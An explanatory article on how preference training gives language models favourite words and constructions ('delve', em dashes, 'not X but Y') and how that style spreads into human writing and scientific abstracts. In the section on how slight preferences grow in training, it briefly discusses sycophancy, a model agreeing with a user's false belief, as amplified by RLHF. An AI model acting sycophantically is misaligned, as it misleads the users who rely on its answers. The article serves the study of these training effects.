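# How AI writing style and human language shape each other

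## The loop between model style and human language

The verb "delve" became more common in scientific abstracts soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Its early versions used "delve" far more often than people did, typically where a person would have written "explore" or "examine". About a year after the release, Hiromu Yakura, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, noticed that he was using the word more himself, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*. He then looked for the same change in other people. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that "delve" rose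 in unscripted podcast conversation and later fell back.

The example contains most of a loop with four links. Training gives a model a style, meaning words, punctuation and constructions that it produces more often than human writers did before late 2022. People encounter this style in what they read, in drafts that a model writes or corrects for them, and in conversation with chatbots. Their own language and their judgment of good writing may then move towards it. Developers collect new text and new ratings from the same population and train the next models on them. Any of these links could fail while the others hold. People might read a lot of model prose and go on writing as before, or a developer might train mainly on older text.

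Contact between people and models is large enough to matter. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the number of weekly LLM users at over one billion, with significant traffic from people who want help with writing.

People influence model training through the text they produce and the ratings they give to model answers. Researchers already worried that models trained on the output of earlier models would lose variety, and some expected original human language to prevent this. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent safeguard if speakers have absorbed model vocabulary. Ratings have a similar problem. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out that developers treat people's ratings as an independent source of truth, although the model may already have influenced the raters. If a user adopts an opinion from a chatbot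 and later rewards the chatbot for it, the training process counts that rating as new evidence when it isn't. Qiu and colleagues are writing about beliefs, but the same double counting could happen with style if a rater likes a phrase because earlier models made it familiar.

### Language change before LLMs

Human language was already changing before language models began to influence it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a language as a codebook, a table of words and meanings that a community shares and maintains. People can build one through contact alone. In Nicaragua, deaf children at a newly expanded school turned the separate sign systems they had used at home into a language with hierarchical structure within two cohorts of pupils. Something similar happens on a small scale whenever two people talk. Partners who repeatedly describe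 the same abstract figure to each other begin with a long sentence and end with a short phrase, "the ice skater".

Media spread such changes further than conversation can. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) mentions the printing press, which helped to standardise written language, and then the telephone, the internet and social media. Events also affect which words people use. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, "pandemic", "vaccine" and "mask" surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined, and "prompt" rose after 2022 because people had begun to write prompts. These words are obviously linked to something in the world, but "delve" and "meticulous" have no such link to chatbots, which is part of why their rise is interesting.

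A rise in a word's use after November 2022 is weak evidence of LLM influence by itself, since some words would have risen anyway. The linguists Tom Juzek and Karolina Rudnicka take roughly this view in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. They think LLMs are much more likely to be speeding up changes already under way than to be changing English on their own. Rudnicka compares the shift to the arrival of mass literacy in the nineteenth century.

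Yakura told Scientific American that AI is "not a special technology" in its influence on behaviour, and that it differs from earlier influences in speed and scale. The paper by Yakura and colleagues adds a structural difference. A newspaper gives every reader the same text, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, in something like a conversation, yet all the answers come from the same underlying distribution of words. Millions of people talk to a handful of systems, an arrangement closer to early broadcasting than to social media. Broadcasters and editors also adapted to their audiences, but a chatbot's whole style is periodically rebuilt from a statistical record of what people have written and liked.

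### From base model to assistant

That rebuilding happens in stages. In the longest one, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a large collection of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, a plant-breeding treaty and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

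The difference comes from post-training, which developers usually begin by showing the base model many questions with good answers, so that it learns the format. Next they train it on people's preferences, a stage that Lambert describes as largely about style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. A newer kind of post-training rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems, so raters' tastes have much less influence.

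The raw material of the preference stage is preference data. A rater sees a prompt with two model answers and picks the better one, and the developer records which answer won and which lost. Training needs far more verdicts than raters can supply, so developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, whose job is to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a language model with its final layer altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any answer. The standard way to turn two scores into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry formula:

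P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.5 and the formula gives about 0.62, so the reward model in effect predicts that raters would choose A 62 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.50, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula depends only on the difference.

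The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.47 if the rater picked A and about 0.97 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice moves the scores more. Once the reward model predicts well enough, the assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly.

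The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons for choosing an answer. If the chosen answers tend to be more accurate and to contain a certain word, the score can rise with both. This is one way a model could acquire favourite words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, trace some of these words to slight preferences among raters.

Comparisons of models before and after post-training fit this picture. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared model and human texts on six dimensions of style, and Llama 3.1, a base model, came closest to the human texts overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did very well. The paper gives two possible explanations. Davinci-002 had no preference training or instruction tuning, and it was the newest model tested whose training data contained no text from earlier LLMs. The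 comparison cannot separate the effects of these two factors. Not every model without a chat format did well. GPT-3.5-turbo in text-completion mode did very well or very badly depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed.

Developers do not always follow the three-step recipe today. Some skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization. Lambert also describes a shift from human data towards synthetic data, including judgments made by other models instead of people. When a model rates the answers, style can pass from one generation of models to the next even if no person's taste has changed.

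### Three reasons a word becomes more common

In August 2026 a Pew Research Center team found that certain words and phrases had spiked on the web since ChatGPT's release, according to a news report that Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) relayed. Three different events could produce such a spike. A model may have written the text, a person may have written it and had a model edit it, or a person may have picked up the word and used it unaided, which is called uptake here. If the number of abstracts containing "delve" rises from 5 to 20 per 1,000, the 15 additional abstracts could be any mixture of the three.

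When an LLM edits a text, the author is still human, but the language changes a good deal. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 3,000 human-written passages with versions that an LLM had improved. The LLM versions had longer and more complex words, more of certain syntactic constructions, and a less varied vocabulary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with expert comments on them and the writers' own revisions. LLMs that revised the essays in response to the expert comments altered the style and the argument throughout, which the human revisers did not. Rudnicka found that both ChatGPT and the writing tool Grammarly delete the phrase "in order to" and avoid contractions such as "gonna".

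Only uptake is a change in human language, since the other two change how people produce documents. A scientist who pastes in a polished abstract may never say or think "delve", and the word would disappear from that scientist's abstracts if the tool did. After uptake the word would stay, because it is now part of the vocabulary the person uses when speaking or writing alone. Editing may well lead to uptake later, though, because someone who reads and approves fifty edited drafts is repeatedly exposed to the editor's vocabulary.

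Researchers can rarely tell from written text alone which of the three has occurred. Linguists used to assume that a person had written whatever they were studying, and Anderson and colleagues call the loss of that assumption "human-authorship indeterminacy". Juzek told the Reuters Institute that proving the cause would require either a reliable AI detector or honest answers from authors about their use of AI, and that researchers can't be confident of getting either. Several research groups have therefore turned to unscripted speech, where people can't paste in AI text.

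The three cases matter differently for the loop. A model trained on web pages learns from an extra "delve" whether a program or a person put it there, so the text branch can close without any change in people's vocabulary. The ratings branch requires a change in people, at least where people do the rating, because it depends on what they have come to like.

### Spread, homogenisation and lock-in

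Writers on this subject often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Spread means that model-typical forms appear in more texts or in more people's language. Showing it requires dated counts and a credible estimate of what would have happened without LLMs. One such estimate is a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases (here, words that LLMs do not overuse) that followed the same trend as the studied word before November 2022. Showing spread among people, not just in texts, also requires that the counts come from language produced without LLM help.

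Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of language across writers or speakers. Showing it requires comparing how much people differ from one another before and after AI use, and a rise in the average use of some feature is not enough. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) represents each author's style as a set of probabilities over linguistic features and averages the difference between all pairs of authors, where identical styles have a difference of zero. In one version of the paper's mathematical model, every author ends up mixing a preferred style with that of a shared language model.

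Spread and homogenisation can each happen without the other. Suppose a construction has a share of 10% in one writer's preferred style and 30% in another's, and both writers settle halfway between their preferred share and a model's share of 50%. They end at 30% and 40%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 10. If retraining then raises the model's share to 70%, the writers move to 40% and 50%. The construction has spread further, but the gap is still 10 points, because the narrowing depends on how strongly the writers conform, not on the model's share. Writers can also converge without adopting any model-typical form, for example by all dropping their regional words. Thejaswi and colleagues note that some convergence is useful, since shared conventions make writing easier to follow.

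The strongest claim is lock-in. Qiu and colleagues use the term for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish, and their formal definition requires the change to be irreversible. A writing style would be locked in if it dominated and lasted because the loop kept reinforcing it. Evidence of this would have to cover several generations of models and show that the style survives a disturbance, such as a new group of raters or a developer's attempt to train it away. It would also have to show that the loop is the cause, since a style can last simply because readers find it clear. "Delve" spread but was not locked in, since speakers dropped it again and later GPT models stopped overusing it. A whole style could still persist, however, while individual words come and go.

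Mathematical models can at least show which conditions favour lock-in. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which users choose among a model's outputs, the model is retrained on their choices, and their tastes drift towards what it produces. If the model is trained only on the chosen outputs, an output with a large enough early advantage eventually displaces all the others. If each round also includes enough text from outside the loop, such as human writing from before LLMs, the system settles into the same mix of outputs wherever it started. Whether real assistants are at risk therefore depends partly on the share of their training data that comes from outside the loop, which outsiders seldom know.

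## How training on human ratings gives models favourite words

Developers rarely disclose what text a commercial model trained on or who rated its answers, so researchers have had to look for the source of its favourite words indirectly. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched biomedical abstracts in the PubMed database for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 with no evident cause in science or world events. They kept 21 words, among them "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that ChatGPT-3.5 also used significantly more than the human authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. This excluded words such as "mash", whose use rose tenfold although ChatGPT isn't known to favour it.

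Juzek and Ward then went through the stages at which a model could acquire such a habit. The words were far rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which suggests that the model isn't simply reproducing how often they appear in its training text. These collections are only stand-ins, though, because the real training data is secret.

A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 counts against architecture as the main cause of the habit. The Base and Chat versions share an architecture and differ mainly in post-training. Juzek and Ward gave both versions 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones, and measured how hard each word was to predict (per-word entropy, where lower means easier). For Base, the two sets were about equally hard, at 1.616 and 1.633. For Chat, the figures were 1.051 for the human abstracts and 0.886 for ChatGPT's, so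 something in post-training had made ChatGPT-like prose more predictable. The measure covers whole abstracts, though, and can't show that the 21 words made the difference.

To test raters' taste directly, Juzek and Ward paid 201 people in India to choose between two versions of a short abstract. ChatGPT had written one version with several of the 21 words and the other with none. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference. They tended to reject the version with the words when its first sentence contained "delve". In the remaining pairs they chose the version with the words slightly more often, but the difference could have been chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also blame their own materials, because making ChatGPT use a word like "surpasses" where it doesn't fit makes an abstract worse, even for people who like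 the word.

### Comparing Llama before and after post-training

In a 2025 study, Juzek and Ward chose the words to test by comparing two small Llama 3.2 models, Base and Instruct. They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and dropped the very short ones, leaving 9,853. They cut each abstract in half and had both models continue the first half. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and chatty remarks from the results. This left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. A program grouped the forms of each word, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together.

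The adjective "nuanced" showed the largest relative increase, from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of these more often than the human authors had in the real second halves of the abstracts. The 814 words include 28 of 32 that earlier research had identified as typical of LLMs.

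Each word then received a score based on its frequency f in the two models:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (f_Instruct(w) - f_Base(w)) / f_Base(w)

A word's score is its percentage increase divided by 1,000. "Underscore", which rose by 2,829%, scores about 2.8, and "of", which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores. The scores of very rare words are unstable. A frequency of 0.6 per million in Base's output is only one or two occurrences, so one more "nuanced" from Base would have cut that word's score sharply. "Radar" reached the top 20 because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar and Instruct kept to the subject when Base did not.

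Base and Instruct differ in more than preference training. Instruct also went through safety training, training in tool use, and instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Juzek and Ward set these aside because none was known to cause word overuse. That is a reasonable working assumption, but they did not test it here.

### The rating experiment

For the second part of the study, GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded texts shorter than 90 or longer than 110 words. Because of the earlier trouble with "delve", they also discarded any text that contained one of the 21 notorious words. That left 8,710 texts. They paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring variants of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score, apart from two substitutions to match length.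 Llama Instruct wrote both texts in each pair, this time without being told which words to use. The high-scoring variants averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

The 400 recruits came from Global South countries where English is official or widely spoken, because technology companies often hire raters in such places. About 90% were from Africa. Each person was asked to judge 20 of these pairs and complete a few checks, such as reading a text that said halfway through to click the left button. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, most of whom had failed that check, and dropped ratings made too fast for someone to have read even part of the text. They kept 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings, about 135 per pair.

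The participants chose the variant rich in favoured words 52.4% of the time. A chi-square test suggests this is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01), but the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. The paper also fits a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, and gets the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The paper reports this estimate as highly significant, but it compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%, the rate expected if people had no preference. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Researchers usually ask for about two, so the evidence for a preference is weaker than the paper suggests.

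Participants chose the high-scoring variant only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. These averages imply that the word occurred in about eight of the 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward think it may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seems to have done in India. They had filtered out 21 words, but not "nuanced", so participants who were wary of AI vocabulary could still see it. They hadn't planned this comparison, and eight pairs could differ from the rest in other ways.

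This result casts doubt on whether the score measures what raters like. "Nuanced" alone adds about 8.3 points, so these pairs had the widest score gaps and should have shown the strongest preference if it did. Oddly, these raters also avoided the word that increased most in post-training. Either the raters whose choices trained Llama had not yet become wary of it, or something other than raters' taste made it common.

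Juzek and Ward list further limits. They studied one model family and one kind of English. The high-scoring variants may share sentence patterns that raters liked for their own sake, although an inspection of the pairs found no clear case. The participants also earned about $15 an hour, whereas companies often underpay and rush their raters.

### How a slight preference can grow in training

If the preference is real, it is still small, and "underscore" became 29 times as common. Training can close some of that distance because it pushes a model repeatedly towards whatever scores higher. In the standard mathematical account, the developer looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution is:

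p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here p0(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, training can move the model a long way. Direct preference optimization, which Meta used for Llama 3, is designed to reach the same solution.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 52.4% preference into a reward gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If every answer with a certain feature gets a reward 0.096 higher than an otherwise equal answer without it, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.096/β). The last column of the table shows the result for a feature that begins in 10% of answers.

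| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |

This is only an illustration. The tested texts differed in many words at once, so no single word accounted for the whole 0.096 gap. If ten words shared the gap equally, the odds of each would grow by a factor of about 1.2 at β = 0.05. Actual training may also not reach the ideal solution.

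*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general condition for when a feature becomes more common. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its first theorems hold for any measurable feature of an answer. A feature becomes more common exactly when the answers that have it have a higher average of exp(r/β) than the answers that don't. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value means strong pressure.) Under weak pressure, this means a higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the average, so a word could in principle spread even if the answers that contain it score slightly lower on average. The size of the change also depends on the starting model. In the example above, a feature that begins in 1% of answers would reach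 only about 6%, and one that the starting model never produces would not grow at all.

### When reward models exaggerate human taste

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned a preference exactly as strong as the raters'. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on five features common in LLM answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Of the five, jargon is the closest to the use of particular words.

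The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of the two rewritten versions, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, the researchers collected 100 pairs, had three people judge each one, and compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

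Human choices correlated with the features at -0.12 on average, so people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions. A strong reward model's choices correlated at +0.36. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed in over 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for structure, since people liked lists too.

The training data partly explains the reward models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had picked it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list-like structure, they had picked it 65.5% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is about as slight as the one Juzek and Ward measured for favoured words, yet the reward models favoured jargon much more than the human judges in the experiment did.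 Some of that gap may exist because the judges, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, liked jargon less than the raters behind the training data did.

To correct the reward models, the researchers used the same kind of rewriting. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. The new training data therefore included, for example, many jargon-filled answers that lost. This additional training lowered the average disagreement with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed the models' scores on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. It rose by about four points each for structure and sycophancy, because the models had not been favouring these features more than people did and the new examples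 made them favour the features too little. The method also requires a developer to know in advance which feature to correct.

More data may remove part of the problem without such targeting. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using users' votes instead of paid ratings. As the models grew, they became more neutral about style and better at rejecting well-written answers that contained errors. They did not improve with scale on tests of subjective preference, whether judged by people or AI, partly because some of those judgments favour a richer or longer style. A larger reward model might therefore stop rewarding jargon that its raters don't prefer, but still reward the styles they do.

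OpenAI has documented one case in which a reward caused a favourite word. After the release of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the rise to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above otherwise similar answers. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and the word also spread to other modes. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as example answers or preference data. By the time the company removed the signal, GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that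 goblins became more frequent again in that model, which never had the Nerdy personality. The case confirms that a misplaced reward can create a verbal habit, and that the habit can continue after the reward is removed. It doesn't show that human raters caused models to overuse "delve", because the accounts describe a faulty reward signal and don't mention raters' taste.

### Dialect, age, haste and words already on the rise

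If raters do prefer certain words, the best-known of several proposed explanations is dialect. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern discussed the idea that "delve" is more common in African varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, and that raters from African countries passed it on to ChatGPT. In their first paper, Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable text samples from different countries, and did not find them especially prevalent in any one variety. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. In PubMed, "delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words in 2020. At similar rates, a sample would contain the word once or not at all, and even a threefold difference between two countries would be hard to detect.

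The rating experiments don't settle the matter, because the first recruited only in India and the second mostly in Africa, and neither had a comparison group from Britain or the United States. But their results for individual words fit poorly with the dialect account. The Indian participants tended to reject "delve", and the mostly African participants tended to reject "nuanced".

Raters' age might also explain why they like these words and not others. Commercial raters tend to be young, and the participants in the 2025 study were 30 on average. Almost all of the 21 words had been growing more common for years before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward suggest that word overuse might be ordinary change between generations, which training on young raters' choices then accelerates. The earlier rise alone can't explain the difference between Llama Base and Llama Instruct, because the two share the same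 pretraining text. Testing the age explanation would require a separate group of older raters, which neither study recruited.

In the last account, the cause is the rating task itself. A rater who skims two unfamiliar texts under time pressure may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality because it is quicker to spot than an error. The 2025 experiment could have missed much of this effect, since it dropped the fastest ratings and paid more than many raters earn. This account is perhaps the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can vary only the time allowed. It also calls for a different remedy, since hiring a more varied group of raters could help if the cause is dialect or age but would do little if they all had to hurry.

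### Em dashes and "not X but Y"

Research in 2026 has moved from single words to punctuation and sentence patterns, where the role of raters is less clear. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that models' use of the em dash comes from markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type common on the websites models train on. Markdown uses dashes and hyphens to mark boundaries. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and lists but can keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation.

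Freeburg had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17. When the prompt ruled out markdown, GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.2. The differences between companies suggest that post-training largely sets the rate. Post-training can also lower the rate, since Llama 3.1 Base produced a few dashes and the Instruct version produced none. Freeburg also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted em dash frequency in response to users' preferences.

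The evidence for markdown as the origin is much weaker. Llama Base's tendency to use dashes amounts to four in 8,186 words. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain many dashes by markdown plus amplification and few dashes by suppression in post-training. One rival explanation is that the training data includes nineteenth-century books, written when dashes were more common. Another is that raters reward the dash because it looks educated. Freeburg considers both compatible with the markdown theory, and the experiments don't distinguish among these explanations.

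The construction "It's not X, it's Y" has attracted even more attention. Estimates of its overuse vary with the definition. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026) cites the detection company Pangram as saying that "not just X but Y" is three times as frequent in AI writing as in human writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites an industry study that counted a broader class, including "rather than" and "does not", and found about 12 times the human rate for GPT-6 Astra. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint that found early signs that models overuse the construction in some genres and underuse it in others.

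Oremus's article includes two theories about the origin of the "not just" pattern. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, considers it plausible that raters gave the pattern high marks because it sounds insightful. The other theory is that the pattern arises because models produce text one word at a time. After "This is", the words "not just" are a likely and safe continuation. An obvious description to reject comes next, and it makes a more striking one easier to produce. On that theory, the pattern could arise even if raters didn't like it.

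*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far, on the equivalent construction in Mandarin. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in a reference collection, for the same length of text. Of the 307 model uses classified, only four were defective, but 52.8% were optional, meaning that the context didn't call for the contrast or the answer had already made it. Among 33 human uses, a third were optional.

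They then looked for the source of the habit at several stages of training. In two public sets of preference data, the chosen answers contained the construction more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7% in one set and 26.5% in the other. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X", even when a separate quality rating scored the two versions equally. A fourth showed a weaker preference for "not X, but Y", and the fifth favoured "Y, not X". Two model families had versions from before and after direct preference optimization, and in both the later version used the construction more.

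All this fits an account based on ratings, but in all five open model families the construction had already become more frequent one stage earlier, when the base model was trained on example answers. Juzek and Ward had assumed that this stage does not contribute to word overuse. The finding makes their assumption harder to rely on, although a Mandarin sentence pattern may behave differently from English vocabulary. Most of the open models also used the construction less than people do, even after post-training, so the large excess appears only in commercial models whose training outsiders cannot inspect. Peng and colleagues describe their training evidence as observational and propose retraining the same model with and without the construction in its preference pairs.

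AI raters could also reinforce the pattern. Peng and colleagues asked two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to compare answers with and without the construction. When the context gave no reason to use it, Claude clearly preferred the answers that included it, and GPT slightly preferred them. Neither judge's preference was stronger when the contrast was needed.

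## How far model-typical style has spread in written text

The habits that models acquire in training began to appear in published text within months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers have measured this most closely in scientific papers, because databases hold millions of dated papers in a fairly constant format. They mainly compare a word's frequency either with the level projected from earlier years (the excess-vocabulary method) or with its frequency in samples of human and model prose (the mixture method).

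### Words above their expected level

The first method is based on how researchers estimated excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which they calculated as the number of recorded deaths minus the number expected from earlier years. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) did the same with words in 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed. For each word, they found the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They then extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to estimate the expected share in 2024. They left out 2023 because LLMs could already have affected that year's abstracts.

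The excess gap is the observed share of abstracts containing a word minus the expected share, and the excess ratio is the observed share divided by the expected share. The gap suits common words such as "potential", which appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected in 2024. The ratio suits rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected. A word with a high ratio can still appear in a small share of texts. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reports increases of 1,500% for "delve" and 1,000% for "underscore" across six databases, but both words were rare before the increase.

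Vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for each year from 2013. No word had a gap above one percentage point until the pandemic. In 2021, 190 words exceeded their threshold for unusual growth, and in 2024, 454 did. The pandemic words were almost all related to the papers' subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were almost all stylistic. Two-thirds of the style words were verbs.

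If LLMs caused the extra 5.2 percentage points of abstracts containing "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. A set of words gives a higher minimum, because an abstract counts if it contains any of them. A set of 291 rarer style words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. For comparison, a similar calculation showed that the share of abstracts about Covid peaked at about 7% in 2021.

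The real share could be much higher, since a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the listed words. The minimum varied from about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia to about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. Some of that variation may come from how people edit. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers might use LLMs just as often but be better at spotting and deleting unnatural words.

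### Estimating the share that models wrote or edited

The mixture method is meant to estimate the share itself. It treats a collection as a blend of two kinds of text, with α as the share that comes from models:

observed = (1 - α) · human + α · model

Suppose that 1% of human abstracts contain a certain word, 21% of model-written ones do, and 5% of this year's abstracts do. If α is the model-written share of this year's abstracts, then 5 = (1 - α) · 1 + α · 21. This simplifies to 4 = 20α, so α is 20%. With the excess-vocabulary method, the four-point gap between 1% and 5% shows only that models processed at least 4% of the abstracts.

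The extra information comes from how often the word appears in model-written abstracts, and the estimate of α depends heavily on it. If only 11% of those abstracts contained the word, the same 5% would imply an α of 40%. Researchers have to produce the model text themselves, so they have to guess which models scientists use and for what tasks.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the method to 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. To make realistic model text, they had an LLM reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write new ones from them. They used the whole vocabulary instead of a single word and searched for the share of LLM-modified sentences (α) that made the observed sentences most probable. By September 2024 the estimated share had reached 22.5% in computer science abstracts,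 18.0% in electrical engineering and 7.7% in mathematics.

They also tested the method on mixtures with a known share of model text, and its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. For November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, it estimated a 2.4% share for computer science, which is a fair measure of its false positives. Having an LLM proofread human-written abstracts raised the estimate by only about one percentage point. The 22.5% therefore mostly reflects rewriting more substantial than grammar correction.

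The researchers generated the model text for these checks themselves, so the checks could not show whether it resembled what scientists were pasting into their papers. For computer science preprints in early 2024, Liang's group estimated 18%, while Geng and Trotta, who prompted models differently, estimated 35%.

### Higher estimates for 2025

That comparison comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who combined the two methods to avoid having to generate model text. They kept the mixture formula but set the unknown model frequency to 100%, its highest possible value. The result is a minimum for α:

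α ≥ (observed - human)/(1 - human)

In December 2025, half of the abstracts in the sample contained "these", against an expected 33%. This 17-point gap puts the minimum share of abstracts that went through a model at 17%. But a third of those abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so they don't add to the gap. Dividing 17 by 67, the percentage of abstracts expected not to contain the word, raises the minimum to 25%.

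Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for sets of words large enough that almost every model-edited text would contain at least one of them. They therefore treat the minimum share of model-edited texts as an estimate of the actual share. In a sample of 1.2 million biomedical papers, they estimated that 68% of the abstracts and 89% of the full papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM use. For 2024, their method gives 31% of abstracts, more than double the earlier minimum of 13.5%, so much of the apparent jump between the two papers is due to the change in method.

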